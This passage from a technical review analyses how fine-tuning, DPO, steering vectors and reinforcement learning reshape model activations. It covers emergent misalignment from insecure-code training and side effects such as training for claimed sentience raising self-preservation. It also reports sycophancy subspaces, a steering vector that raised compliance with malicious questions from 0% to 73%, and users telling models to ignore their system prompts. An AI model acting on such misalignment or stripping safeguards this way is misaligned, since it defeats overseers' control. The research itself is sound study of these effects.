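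| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice, medical advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice, odd aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

The misalignment directions are similar within a format and mostly different across formats. Directions with low cosine similarity can still have the same effect, as the rank-1 adapter showed, so the more important test is whether a direction transfers between models. In an Olmo model trained on medical advice, removing the model's own direction lowered misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. This is only one pair of datasets in one model, but it shows that a misalignment direction does not always transfer.

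The difference of means may be part of the problem, because it also captures unrelated differences, such as how often an answer contains code. Removing it might also remove something that kept the other model's answers safe.

Li and colleagues also found that misalignment is strongest on questions that resemble the training data. For each of 12 combinations of model and dataset, they measured the distance

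$$d(h) = 1 - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{train}})$$

between the original model's activation $h$ on a question and its average activation on the training prompts. Grouping the questions by distance, they found an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were. For the models before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. When they instead prompted models to be evil, the relationship varied from model to model and averaged −0.08.

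They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. The evidence counts against a switch that turns on equally for every question. But a rank-1 adapter could produce the same pattern with a single direction, because $a \cdot x$ will tend to be larger for inputs that resemble the training inputs. The model would then move toward the same persona on every question, but further on some than on others.

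### Low rank and full fine-tuning generalize differently

The efficiency account implies that available capacity should matter. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by training Qwen2.5 32B on insecure code, using adapters of several ranks and full fine-tuning. They also measured the cosine similarity between the average shift in activations and a misalignment direction.

| Training | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Cosine with misalignment direction |
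|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | +0.17 |
| Rank 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | – |
| Rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | +0.11 |
| Rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | at most 1.6% | −0.10 |

The smallest adapter caused the most general misalignment. The prose column matters because higher-rank models answered more questions with code, which the judge doesn't count as misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a rank-1 adapter has too little capacity to learn a specialized way of writing insecure code, so it instead learns a persona that would write such code. An adapter with more capacity can learn the narrow skill without the persona.

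In a related experiment, the training prompts explicitly asked for the bad behavior, so the model could fit the data without changing its persona. This method, called inoculation prompting, reduced misalignment from 4.75% to zero, which supports the shortcut explanation.

The effect of rank is not general. Qwen2.5 7B and 14B showed little misalignment on insecure code at any rank. Full fine-tuning of the 32B model on bad medical advice made about 22% of its answers misaligned. Wang and colleagues also saw strong effects in GPT-4o from both code and advice. Full fine-tuning therefore protected only some combinations of model and data. The movement away from the misalignment direction under full fine-tuning is also not specific to harmful data, because training on secure code caused a similar movement.

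The cosines in the table are small. Even at rank 1, only about 3% of the squared length of the activation shift lay along the misalignment direction. A much larger part, 56% to 64%, lay along the difference between the instruction-tuned model and its base model. All four instruction-tuned models that Drake and Eberstadt compared had moved back toward the base model, with cosines of 0.75 to 0.80, whether they had learned secure or insecure code and with either method. The trait that researchers notice can come from a small part of a shift that is mostly common to all the runs.

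Drake and Eberstadt also question whether the misalignment direction is a single axis. The directions from the base and instruction-tuned models had a cosine similarity of 0.80, but this fell to 0.31 after whitening, which rescales activations so that naturally large variations don't dominate. Adding one model's direction to another model that shared only its pretraining caused some misalignment (2.83%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions). Drake and Eberstadt describe the persona as a structured subspace with a partly shared component.

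### A drift that different traits share

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) extended the question from misalignment to 24 traits, including narcissism, cooperation, risk-taking and concern for animals. They trained or prompted three models to show each trait, then measured all the others. The typical side effect was about a quarter as large as the intended change. Surprisingly, training a model to claim sentience increased its drive for self-preservation, and training it to be cooperative made it more willing to help with harmful requests.

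Three factors accounted for about half of the variation in behavior across 19 of the traits. The first groups narcissism with power-seeking and sycophancy, the second contrasts agreeableness with punitiveness, and the third combines honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics. All three appeared in each of the models. The behavioral changes are therefore fairly low-dimensional, though the factors leave about half of the variation unexplained.

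Some of the change from training has little to do with the trait being trained. Hunter and colleagues define drift as the average effect on a trait from training runs that targeted other traits. Drift alone predicted the side effects of supervised fine-tuning with a rank correlation of 0.58. In Qwen3.5 9B, drift moved traits toward the base model's behavior (correlation of 0.88 across traits). Training on neutral examples moved traits in similar directions, but less far.

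In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers looked for the same structure in activations. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 8B base model on each of 24 traits and recorded the average shift on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosine similarities, from 0.09 to 0.84, even when the two traits had opposite effects on behavior. A shared component made up about 52% of the length of each shift, or 27% of its squared length. After the researchers removed it, the shifts for behaviorally opposite traits still pointed no further apart than those for random pairs. Of the six behavioral factors in that version, only empathy reappeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict.

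This shared component cannot be a return to the base model, because training started from a base model. It may reflect what the 24 datasets had in common, such as their question-and-answer format. The neutral prompts may also have hidden much of the structure specific to each trait. A spiteful model might be spiteful only in response to certain questions, and its activations on a neutral prompt would then show little of the trait. Repeating the comparison on prompts that bring out each trait would test this.

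Shared drift also affects predictions made with persona vectors. If almost any fine-tuning moves a model some distance along a trait's direction, the raw shift overstates how much of the trait came from the data. Subtracting the shift of a second model, trained on neutral examples in the same format, would give a better estimate.

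## Preference training as a shift along one shared direction

In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO works much like a steering vector, moving nearly every activation along the same few directions while leaving the model's concepts and knowledge largely intact. They conclude that DPO teaches a model "how to behave, not what to believe". A short derivation and some experiments support the claim about shared directions, but there is much less support for the claim that concepts and knowledge stay largely intact.

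### The gradient for one next token

With the last-layer activation $h$ and the output vectors $w_y$ from the account of refusal, a token's log-probability is

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = w_y \cdot h - \log Z, \qquad Z = \sum_t e^{w_t \cdot h}.$$

The term $Z$ covers the whole vocabulary, so it is the same for every token at that position. It therefore cancels when we compare a preferred token $y^+$ with a dispreferred one $y^-$:

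$$\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x) = v \cdot h, \qquad v = w_{y^+} - w_{y^-}.$$

The DPO loss for this pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta[v \cdot h - c])$, where $c$ is the same gap in the frozen reference model. The change in $h$ that lowers the loss fastest is

$$-\nabla_h \ell = \beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta[v \cdot h - c]\big)\,v.$$

Everything in front of $v$ is a positive number, so the prompt affects how hard the loss pushes but not the direction.

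For the three first words in the refusal example, "Sure" (1, 0, 0), "I" (0, 1, 0) and "Sorry" (0, 0, 1), a pair that prefers "I" to "Sure" gives $v$ = (−1, 1, 0). With $\beta = 1$, the push is (−0.5, 0.5, 0) at the start of training and about (−0.12, 0.12, 0) once the gap has grown by 2. Unlike in SFT, "Sorry" gets no push, however probable it is.

### Where the derivation stops

The vector $v$ is specific to one pair of tokens. If a second example prefers "Sorry" to "Sure", its vector is (−1, 0, 1), which has a cosine of only 0.5 with the first. A third example might correct a needless refusal by preferring "Sure" to "I", and its vector is exactly opposite to the first. As Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) point out in *MetaSteer*, the identity alone doesn't imply a common direction when the pair varies.

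Raina and colleagues expect preference pairs to cluster around a few traits, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which would keep the total update low-rank. This is plausible for refusals, which tend to begin similarly, but less so for DPO on thousands of stock phrases, where each pair contrasts different words.

A second problem arises with whole answers, because two answers share a context only up to the first token where they differ. After that token, their preceding words and activations differ, so $Z$ no longer cancels. Jafari and colleagues note that the identity is exact only at the first differing token. If two 200-token answers differ from the first token, the derivation covers only one of the 200 positions.

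The identity also holds for any model that computes probabilities this way, whether or not it was trained with DPO and whatever the rank of its weight changes. Finding out how many directions DPO uses therefore requires measurements.

### Measured shifts in Llama 2 7B

Raina and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on two public sets of human preferences. For each held-out prompt, they subtracted the last-layer activation before training from the activation after training, then averaged these shifts. Most shifts had a cosine of 0.92 to 0.96 with the average. In a matrix of the shifts, the second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first. The shifts were most concentrated along one direction in layers 22 to 30.

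These figures allow for many smaller directions. At a cosine of 0.94, about 12% of a shift's squared length lies off the average direction. If the second singular value is below a tenth of the first, each other direction accounts for at most about 1% of the total, so that 12% must be spread across roughly a dozen directions or more.

The tail may explain an apparent conflict with Pan and colleagues, who found that the number of directions needed to describe DPO's effect was still rising at the last layer. They excluded the part of the shift that all requests share, while Raina and colleagues kept it. Both measurements would be right if DPO produced one large shared shift and many small adjustments that depend on the prompt.

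It is also unclear how much of the shared shift is specific to preferences, because fine-tuned models share a good deal of drift whatever trait the data targets. Training on the same pairs with shuffled labels would separate the two effects, but Raina and colleagues report no such control.

To test the direction's effect on behavior, they also added a vector to the base model's activations. This raised a judge's alignment ratings and reduced toxicity up to a moderate strength, beyond which the answers drifted away from the request. Subtracting the average shift from the trained model's activations undid the gains and nearly restored the base model's behavior. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering vectors tend to work well when the individual activation differences used to compute them point in similar directions, so the high cosines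 make this result believable.

The paper is inconsistent about which vector it used. It describes the added vector as the difference between two tokens' output vectors, which comes from the derivation, and the subtracted vector as the average shift, which is measured. Its conclusion treats the two as the same. Without the cosine similarity between them, the experiments support a shared direction but don't confirm that the derivation explains it.

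The subtraction test adds less evidence than it seems to. If every last-layer activation has moved by nearly the same vector, subtracting that vector nearly restores the original activations. Only the output layer comes after these activations, so the original behavior has to return.

### Behavior and belief

A change in a model's beliefs could be as easy to reverse as a superficial change, so the reversal doesn't establish that alignment is superficial, as Raina and colleagues infer it is. Marks and Tegmark found a direction for truth, so a model that came to treat different statements as true might also shift mainly along one direction. We therefore can't tell from a shift's low dimension whether the model's beliefs changed or only its habits of speech.

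The last layer is also a poor place to look for beliefs. Its activations serve mainly to choose the next token, so almost any change earlier in the network will look like a change in output there. A better test is whether training affects judgments that the preference pairs never covered. Nguyen found that tuned models favor harmless tasks even when predicting the user's next message. This is some evidence of a deeper change, though it concerns post-training as a whole and not DPO alone.

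### Toxicity and the feed-forward neurons

DPO can look far more diffuse at the level of neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, trained four base models on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, then tested them on 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. They focused on the feed-forward (MLP) layers, whose output is a sum over neurons,

$$\sum_i m_i u_i.$$

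Each neuron $i$ contributes its output vector $u_i$ multiplied by its activation $m_i$. Earlier work had attributed DPO's effect to a few neurons with toxic output vectors. To test this, Yang and colleagues set the activations of the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their post-DPO averages and left the rest of the model as it was before DPO. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity.

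Training barely changed the neurons' output vectors, with cosine similarities of 0.99 between the vectors before and after. It mainly changed the activations, by small amounts across all the neurons. The contribution along the toxicity direction fell for between 52% and 58% of neurons and rose for the rest, for a small net reduction in each layer. The toxicity direction is a linear probe that separates toxic comments from others with over 91% accuracy.

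The table gives average toxicity scores from an automatic classifier, where lower is better.

| Intervention | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 256 toxic neurons set to DPO values | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Steering against the toxicity direction | 0.310 | 0.335 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
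| Small edits to 55% of neurons | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |

Steering with one vector at the last layer achieved 50% to 94% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The edits in the last row change each selected neuron's activation by 1%, up or down depending on whether its output vector points toward or away from toxicity. These edits reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, although the models' text overlapped somewhat less with reference sentences.

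A change spread over every neuron can still be one-dimensional in the activations. Suppose two neurons have output vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and training raises each neuron's activation by 0.5. The total shift is (1, 0), which differs from both neurons' output directions. Yang and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with those of Raina and colleagues.

The study measured movement along only one chosen direction and did not count the others, so its results don't confirm that preference training causes a low-dimensional change. In GPT-2 Medium, the study also tested three toxicity directions, each corresponding to a different kind of toxic word. Many neurons were aligned with toxicity along one direction and against it along another, so toxicity probably has more than one dimension.

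### A preference signal in the middle layers

In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) copied activations from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct into its base model, one layer at a time, to find the layers that matter. The test measured how much more probable the preferred answer was than the rejected one across 80 pairs of answers. The effect was concentrated in the middle layers, and a sparse regression selected layer 8 of 16. Copying a rank-4 approximation of the activations worked as well as copying the full activations.

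This is weak evidence about rank. Chaudhury approximated the activations rather than the difference between the two models, so the four components may mostly describe what all activations have in common. The paper also gives two incompatible figures for the variance these components explain, about 15% in the text and 0.986 in a table. The regression coefficient for layer 8 is negative, so larger differences between the models went with smaller gains. The comparison also can't isolate preference training, because the difference between the Instruct model and its base comes from all of the post-training.

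The location in the middle layers could be consistent with the low-rank shifts in layers 22 to 30 of Llama 2, because a change that begins halfway through the network can persist or grow in later layers.

### Training a vector on preference pairs

If preference training needs only one direction, then training a single vector on preference pairs should work about as well as training weights. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, introduced a way to do this, called bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO). It freezes the model and trains a vector $v$ that it adds to every token's activation at one layer. For a target answer $y_T$ and an opposite answer $y_O$, the loss is

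$$-\log \sigma\big(d\beta\,[\,s_{dv}(y_T) - s_{dv}(y_O)\,]\big),$$

where $s_{dv}(y)$ is how far adding $dv$ raises the answer's log-probability. The number $d$ is randomly 1 or −1 at each step. When it is −1, training subtracts the vector and rewards the opposite answer, so the same vector learns to strengthen the trait in one direction and weaken it in the other.

On Llama 2 7B Chat, adding the power-seeking vector raised GPT-4's rating of that trait from 1.67 to 2.38 on a scale of 1 to 4, and subtracting it lowered the rating to 1.20. Another vector raised the share of malicious questions the model complied with from 0% to 73%, while a difference-of-means vector had no effect on compliance. Four persona vectors left accuracy on a general knowledge test within half a percentage point of the original.

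Cao and colleagues attribute the failure of the difference-of-means method to the data it uses. The method compares activations on a multiple-choice question followed by each of two answer letters, but appending a letter doesn't necessarily make the model's output match that answer. When the appended letter stood for secretly keeping a buried treasure, Llama still advised honesty, even with steering. So when this method produces a poor vector, a good direction for the behavior may still exist.

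The vectors' effects partly overlapped. Adding the wealth-seeking vector to the power-seeking one raised the wealth rating from 1.89 to 2.30 and also raised the power rating further, to 2.67.

### Vectors compared with LoRA and prompting

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. They used AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must work a given concept, such as "terms related to apple trees", into its answer to an unrelated request. Judges give each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three is low.

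Their training method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), drops BiPO's comparison with the original model. They suspect that this comparison limits the vector's effect when the wanted answer is very unlikely, as when an answer about programming has to mention the Golden Gate Bridge. RePS also gives more weight to the steered answer when the original model finds it unlikely. Each concept had 72 training pairs. The columns use different lists of concepts, so scores are comparable only within a column.

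| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| Rank-4 LoRA, RePS | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| One vector, RePS | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| One vector, BiPO | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.18 | – | – |
| Difference of means | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.16 | – | – |

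The single vector came close to LoRA or beat it in five of the six columns. It beat prompting only in the first column and reached a little over 80% of the prompt's score in most of the others. The RePS and BiPO vectors are both single vectors, but the gap between them is larger than any gap between vectors and LoRA. The training method can therefore matter more than the number of directions allowed.

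LoRA's low scores on the larger models probably reflect its training settings. A rank-4 update can make more kinds of change than a single vector can, and Wu and colleagues say that a more thorough search over those settings might have improved LoRA's results.

Xu and colleagues compared the methods at a single layer on ten AxBench concepts. When trained with RePS, a vector scored 1.56 on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 1.65 for LoRA and 1.64 for a full feed-forward matrix. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the vector scored 1.64 and LoRA 1.40. The vector for Gemma has 3,584 entries and the matrix about 51 million, so for these concepts, training many more parameters improved the score very little.

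Prompting again worked best for suppressing a concept when nobody challenged the instruction. On Gemma 3 12B, a prompt that forbade the concept scored 1.30, while subtracting the vector scored 1.04. But in a separate test with 20 rules, when users told the model to ignore its system prompt, the prompt scored 0.43 and the vector 0.87. The judges rated answers one at a time. This method missed most of the detail that answers lost when prompts banned commas, so it may overstate the prompt's lead in the first test.

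All these tests train one concept at a time, but an assistant's preference data combines many, so a vector that installs a single concept doesn't show that DPO on mixed data uses one direction. Jafari and colleagues give a reason to expect more than one. They used DPO to train one set of low-rank attention adapters for many concepts, with the wanted concept as part of the input. For each of 150 concepts, they compared the average shift from these adapters with the difference-of-means direction. The two agreed best for broad changes, such as switching the language or output format, and less well for changes that depend on context, such as how to frame an argument. This pattern is plausible because a switch to French applies to the whole answer, while framing an argument well requires different changes in different places. However, a low cosine with the difference-of-means direction doesn't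 exclude some other fixed direction.

On AxBench, these adapters scored 1.55 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 1.32 for prompting, and they also beat prompting on the other five models. They work on concepts that weren't in their training data, so their output must vary with the input, unlike a fixed vector.

### Why strong steering damages text

Using a steering vector requires choosing its strength. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which is to try several strengths and keep the one that expresses the trait most while coherence stays at 75 or above. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used BiPO to train a vector for seeking a relationship with the user. It tested multipliers from −20 to 20 and found a stable range of only −2 to 2.

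Xu and colleagues separate two effects of strength. For a question with two matched answers, $A_p$ with the wanted trait and $A_n$ with its opposite, they define

$$\text{preference} = \log \frac{P(A_p)}{P(A_n)}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log \frac{P(A_p) + P(A_n)}{1 - P(A_p) - P(A_n)}.$$

Suppose the two answers begin with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and strong steering lowers these to 0.002 and 0.0001. Preference rises from 0.7 to 3.0, but utility falls from −3.5 to −6.2 because the model is even more likely to write something else. Utility is an imperfect measure, since a good answer in different words counts as a failure.

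As the multiplier $m$ grew, preference at first rose in a nearly straight line, then bent and leveled off. Utility was highest near zero and fell in both directions. Xu and colleagues explain this with the region of activation space that a model normally occupies. Later layers have learned to process activations from that region, which is probably curved. Steering moves the activation along a straight line, so a long enough step leaves the region, and the later layers then handle it badly. They model the loss with a decay factor,

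$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p},$$

where $m_0$ is the point on the line nearest the usual region, and $L$ and $p$ set how quickly performance decays. Preference follows $(\alpha m + \beta)\,D(m) + b$, and utility follows $D(m)$ alone, apart from constants. With $m_0 = 0$, $L = 4$, $p = 1$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = b = 0$, preference is 0.8 at a strength of 1, 1.0 at 2 and 0.8 again at 4, while $D$ falls from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.2. Past a strength of 2, more steering weakens even the trait it is meant to strengthen.

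These curves fit the data closely, with $R^2$ usually above 0.95. But each curve has eight or nine parameters, including separate decay settings for positive and negative strengths, so it would fit many smooth humps. The fits also don't measure how far activations lie from the usual region, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

Scaling up a LoRA adapter or a full weight update produced similar curves, so changes with more dimensions than a single vector can also cause damage when pushed too far. Training can limit this damage by accounting for it in the objective. Xu and colleagues did this by training on both answers while widening the gap between them, and their vector for Gemma improved from 1.56 to 1.65 on AxBench, level with LoRA.

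Large vectors also make it harder to show that a particular direction causes a behavior. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) found that vectors strong enough to make a model perform simple word tasks were much larger than the model's natural activation changes. In a Llama model, the right vector had an effect of 0.82, while four other vectors of the same length had almost none or the opposite effect. In a Qwen model, however, the right vector scored 0.54, and three vectors meant for other purposes scored 0.61 to 0.67. A vector's success is therefore good evidence that its direction matters only if other vectors of the same length fail. Raina and colleagues report no such comparison for DPO.

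## Reward-based training in activations and in weights

Comparing activations before and after DPO shows how far they moved, but not whether the model still produces a behavior in the same way. To test this, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed two behaviors through training in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*. They conclude that SFT moves the part of activation space behind a behavior, while reward-based training mostly keeps that part and changes how the model uses it. The evidence for this contrast is thin because their reward-based runs hardly changed the behaviors. Reinforcement learning for code has changed behavior much more clearly, and the weight change it produces spreads over a great many directions.

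### Fitting a subspace to a behavior

The two behaviors are repetition, in which a model gets stuck in a loop, and sycophancy, in which it agrees with whatever the user claims. The researchers collected 2,736 answers for repetition and 6,678 for sycophancy, some with the behavior and some without, and ran them through 23 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

For each answer, they averaged the activity of every feed-forward neuron (458,752 in Llama 3.1 8B) over the tokens that express the behavior, such as the looping phrase or the sentence that agrees with the user. They then trained a classifier to recognize the behavior, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to exactly zero, and kept only the neurons with positive weights. This left 20 to 61 neurons for repetition and 42 to 101 for sycophancy. Finally, they computed the principal components of these neurons'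 activations and defined the behavior's subspace as the span of the components that together explain 90% of the variance. The subspace had 17 dimensions on average for repetition and 9 for sycophancy.

These counts depend heavily on the procedure. The researchers kept an average of 37 neurons per model for repetition, so the subspace could have had at most about 37 dimensions, and 17 is only a moderate reduction. Sycophancy needed 25 components when they measured how much each neuron contributes to its layer's output instead of its activation. In activation space, the first component for sycophancy had an average cosine of only 0.06 with the classifier's direction, so the largest variation among the selected neurons probably has little to do with sycophancy.

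The subspaces influence behavior. When Wang and colleagues strengthened or weakened the part of the activation in the repetition subspace, all 23 models repeated themselves more at the strongest setting than at the weakest, by an average of 12 percentage points.

### Three ways to change a behavior

Near the observed examples, the researchers approximate the probability of a behavior as

$$p \approx \sigma(\beta \cdot z + \tau), \qquad z = U^\top h.$$

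Here $h$ contains the selected neurons' activations, the columns of $U$ are the directions of the subspace, and $z$ is the model's position inside it. The vector $\beta$ sets how strongly that position affects the behavior, $\tau$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is again the logistic function.

Suppose the subspace has one direction, with $\beta = 2$, $\tau = -4$ and a typical position of $z = 1$. The probability of the behavior is then $\sigma(-2)$, or 12%. Training could raise it to 50% by moving the typical position to 2, further into the region linked to the behavior. It could also keep the position at 1 and change its effect on the output, by raising $\beta$ to 4 or $\tau$ to −2. Or it could move the subspace itself, so that the behavior depends on a different combination of neurons and the old $z$ no longer predicts it. Wang and colleagues call a moved subspace rewriting and the other changes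 reweighting, and nobody could distinguish the two from the outputs alone.

To measure whether a subspace has moved, they use the overlap

$$S = \frac{1}{r}\,\lVert U_a^\top U_b \rVert_F^2,$$

which takes the dot product of every direction in one subspace with every direction in the other, adds up the squares and divides by the number of dimensions, $r$. In a plane with two neurons, a one-dimensional subspace is a line. If the line points along (1, 0) before training and (0.8, 0.6) afterwards, the dot product is 0.8 and the overlap is 0.64. Identical lines give 1 and perpendicular lines give 0.

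The overlap does not measure where activations lie along the line. Because it is based on principal components, it also does not detect any shift that all activations share, such as the one DPO caused in Llama 2. High overlap after DPO could therefore result from either a change resembling a steering vector or hardly any change.

### The twelve training runs

The researchers compared training methods using 12 runs of Llama 3.1 8B. For each behavior, they used SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO, once to encourage the behavior and once to discourage it. Every reward-based run used DPO, and none trained the model on scores for its own answers, although the researchers write about reward optimization.

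The repetition score in the table is the share of repeated three-character sequences in the model's text. The sycophancy score measures how much the model prefers the sycophantic answer to the truthful one.

| Behavior | Training | Overlap with base, encouraged | Overlap with base, discouraged | Score, encouraged | Score, discouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | SFT | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
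| Repetition | DPO | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Repetition | SFT, then DPO | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Sycophancy | SFT | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Sycophancy | DPO | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Sycophancy | SFT, then DPO | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.30 |

The average overlap with the base model was 0.745 after SFT (an average angle of 25 degrees) and 0.939 after DPO (8 degrees).

But the DPO runs also changed behavior far less. The gap in sycophancy between the model trained to flatter and the one trained not to was 0.32 with SFT and 0.04 with DPO. For repetition, the DPO model trained to repeat itself scored slightly lower than the one trained not to. DPO had less effect because of its training settings. SFT used a learning rate 20 times as high and ran for 100 to 600 steps, compared with 60 for DPO. The optimizer moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so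 SFT could move the weights 33 to 200 times as far. Since DPO changed the weights and behavior so little, it is unsurprising that the subspace also moved little.

The runs that applied DPO after SFT support the same conclusion. When DPO encouraged repetition in a model that SFT had already trained to repeat itself, the score rose from 0.72 to 0.94 and the subspace overlap with the base model fell from 0.69 to 0.60. So the subspace moved further from the original when DPO had a large effect.

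The repetition overlaps may simply reflect how many of the classifier's chosen neurons were the same, rather than a rotation. The overlaps for the two DPO runs, 0.96 and 0.92, are exactly 24/25 and 23/25, and the reported angles fit one and two right angles among 25. Two sets of 25 neurons that shared 24 or 23 members would give these results if the analysis kept every component instead of stopping at 90% of the variance. If this explanation is right, about seven of the 23 or 24 neurons the classifier chose were different after SFT. This kind of classifier easily swaps one neuron for another that carries nearly the same information, so the change is weak evidence that the behavior moved.

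The sycophancy comparison doesn't have this problem. Its subspaces have 28 or 29 dimensions among 92 neurons, so random subspaces would overlap by about 0.3. The overlap after SFT was 0.77 to 0.80, so most of the original subspace remained. The base model's subspace also still separated sycophantic from truthful answers 81% to 97% as well as the new one did, which makes "rewriting" a strong word for the change.

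The researchers also did not find clear evidence of reweighting. DPO alone also only slightly changed the position in the subspace and its effect on the output. A fairer test would compare SFT and reinforcement learning runs that changed a behavior by the same amount.

### A dial between correct and fast programs

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, used reinforcement learning to change how a model programs. They gave models competitive programming problems and rewarded a program if it passed every test whose input was shorter than a set limit. A slow brute-force program can earn the reward when the limit is 100 characters, but with no limit the program also has to handle large inputs quickly. They trained a separate 32-billion-weight model at each of six limits, starting each from the same SFT model, and repeated the experiment with 7-billion-weight models.

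Training with stricter tests barely changed the share of hard problems that models solved. Their programs exceeded the time or memory limit less often but gave wrong answers more often. The smaller model showed the same pattern on problems of medium difficulty, so this trade-off seems to appear wherever problems are near the limit of what a model can solve.

Some slow programs might also have given wrong answers if they had finished, so the researchers reran the slow programs with 100 times as much time and had a language model judge those that still did not finish. They reclassified 5% to 32% of the time and memory failures as wrong programs, but the trade-off remained.

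They then mixed the weights of a model trained with loose tests and one trained with strict tests:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{loose}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{strict}}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the loose model and $\alpha = 1$ the strict one. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, failures gradually shifted from slowness to wrong answers. This trade-off continued beyond both trained models, and the share of problems solved stayed nearly the same from $\alpha = -0.5$ to 1.5. At more extreme values, the models often ran out of tokens before producing a usable program.

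At $\alpha = 2$, well beyond the strict model, correct programs ran 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's on the 141 problems that both models solved. The speedup was 1.30 on problems where the strict model's program took more than a second. A judge model attributed about half of the improvements to a better algorithm or data structure, so changing $\alpha$ affects more than surface details of the code.

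Any line between two models has one dimension by construction, like the scaled adapter that removed "Not X, but Y". The models trained at intermediate limits are more informative. They fell on the same curve as the mixtures, so separate training runs with different rewards differed in much the same way, at least as measured by these two kinds of failure.

Other scores would show more dimensions. The share of hard problems solved stayed nearly constant as $\alpha$ varied, but the set of solved problems changed. The mixtures solved 24% of the problems at every setting of $\alpha$, 29% at none, and the remaining 47% at only some.

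### What the weight difference looks like

Zheng and colleagues computed the singular values of $\theta_{\text{strict}} - \theta_{\text{loose}}$ for each weight matrix. The ten largest explain only 10% to 19% of the variance (the sum of the squared singular values) within each layer. Even the largest fifth explain less than 80%.

The weight difference is still far from noise, with some strong directions and a very long tail. In a random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the ten largest singular values would account for about 1% of the total. If they account for 10% to 19% here, the stable rank is between 5 and 100, compared with about 1,000 for noise.

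The tail may partly come from the choice of models to compare. The researchers compared two trained models with each other, not with their common starting point. Subtracting one model from the other removes the changes that both training runs made but leaves the random variation specific to each run.

To find the layers responsible for the trade-off, they swapped layers between the two models. The squared weight difference was spread almost evenly over the 64 layers, but swapping the first 16 or the last 16 had little effect on the failures. Swapping the middle 32 reproduced the whole shift, and 8 layers near the center accounted for about half of it. Nearly half of the weight change, measured by squared size, therefore hardly affected this behavior.

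### How a high-rank change can act as one dial

Suppose training adds 0.1 to every diagonal entry of a 100 by 100 weight matrix. The change has rank 100, and its ten largest singular values explain only 10% of the variance. Now suppose inputs about programming lie mostly along the first coordinate, and later layers use only the first output coordinate to choose between a fast program and a simple one. Then only the top-left entry of the change affects that choice. Scaling the full change up or down shifts the choice, and a rank-1 change that adds 0.1 to only that entry would have the same effect. The other 99 diagonal entries matter only for other inputs or other behaviors.

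The same holds for a whole network. If $\Delta$ is the change to all the weights and $a$ is the gradient of some behavioral score, then for small $\alpha$

$$\text{score}(\theta + \alpha\Delta) \approx \text{score}(\theta) + \alpha\,(a \cdot \Delta).$$

Only the part of $\Delta$ along $a$ affects the score, however many other directions $\Delta$ contains.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, study an extreme case, in which $\Delta$ is random noise added to every weight. If the noise has standard deviation $s$, then $a \cdot \Delta$ has standard deviation $s\lVert a \rVert$, no matter how many weights the model has. The best of $N$ random changes improves the score by about

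$$s\,\lVert a \rVert \sqrt{2 \log N},$$

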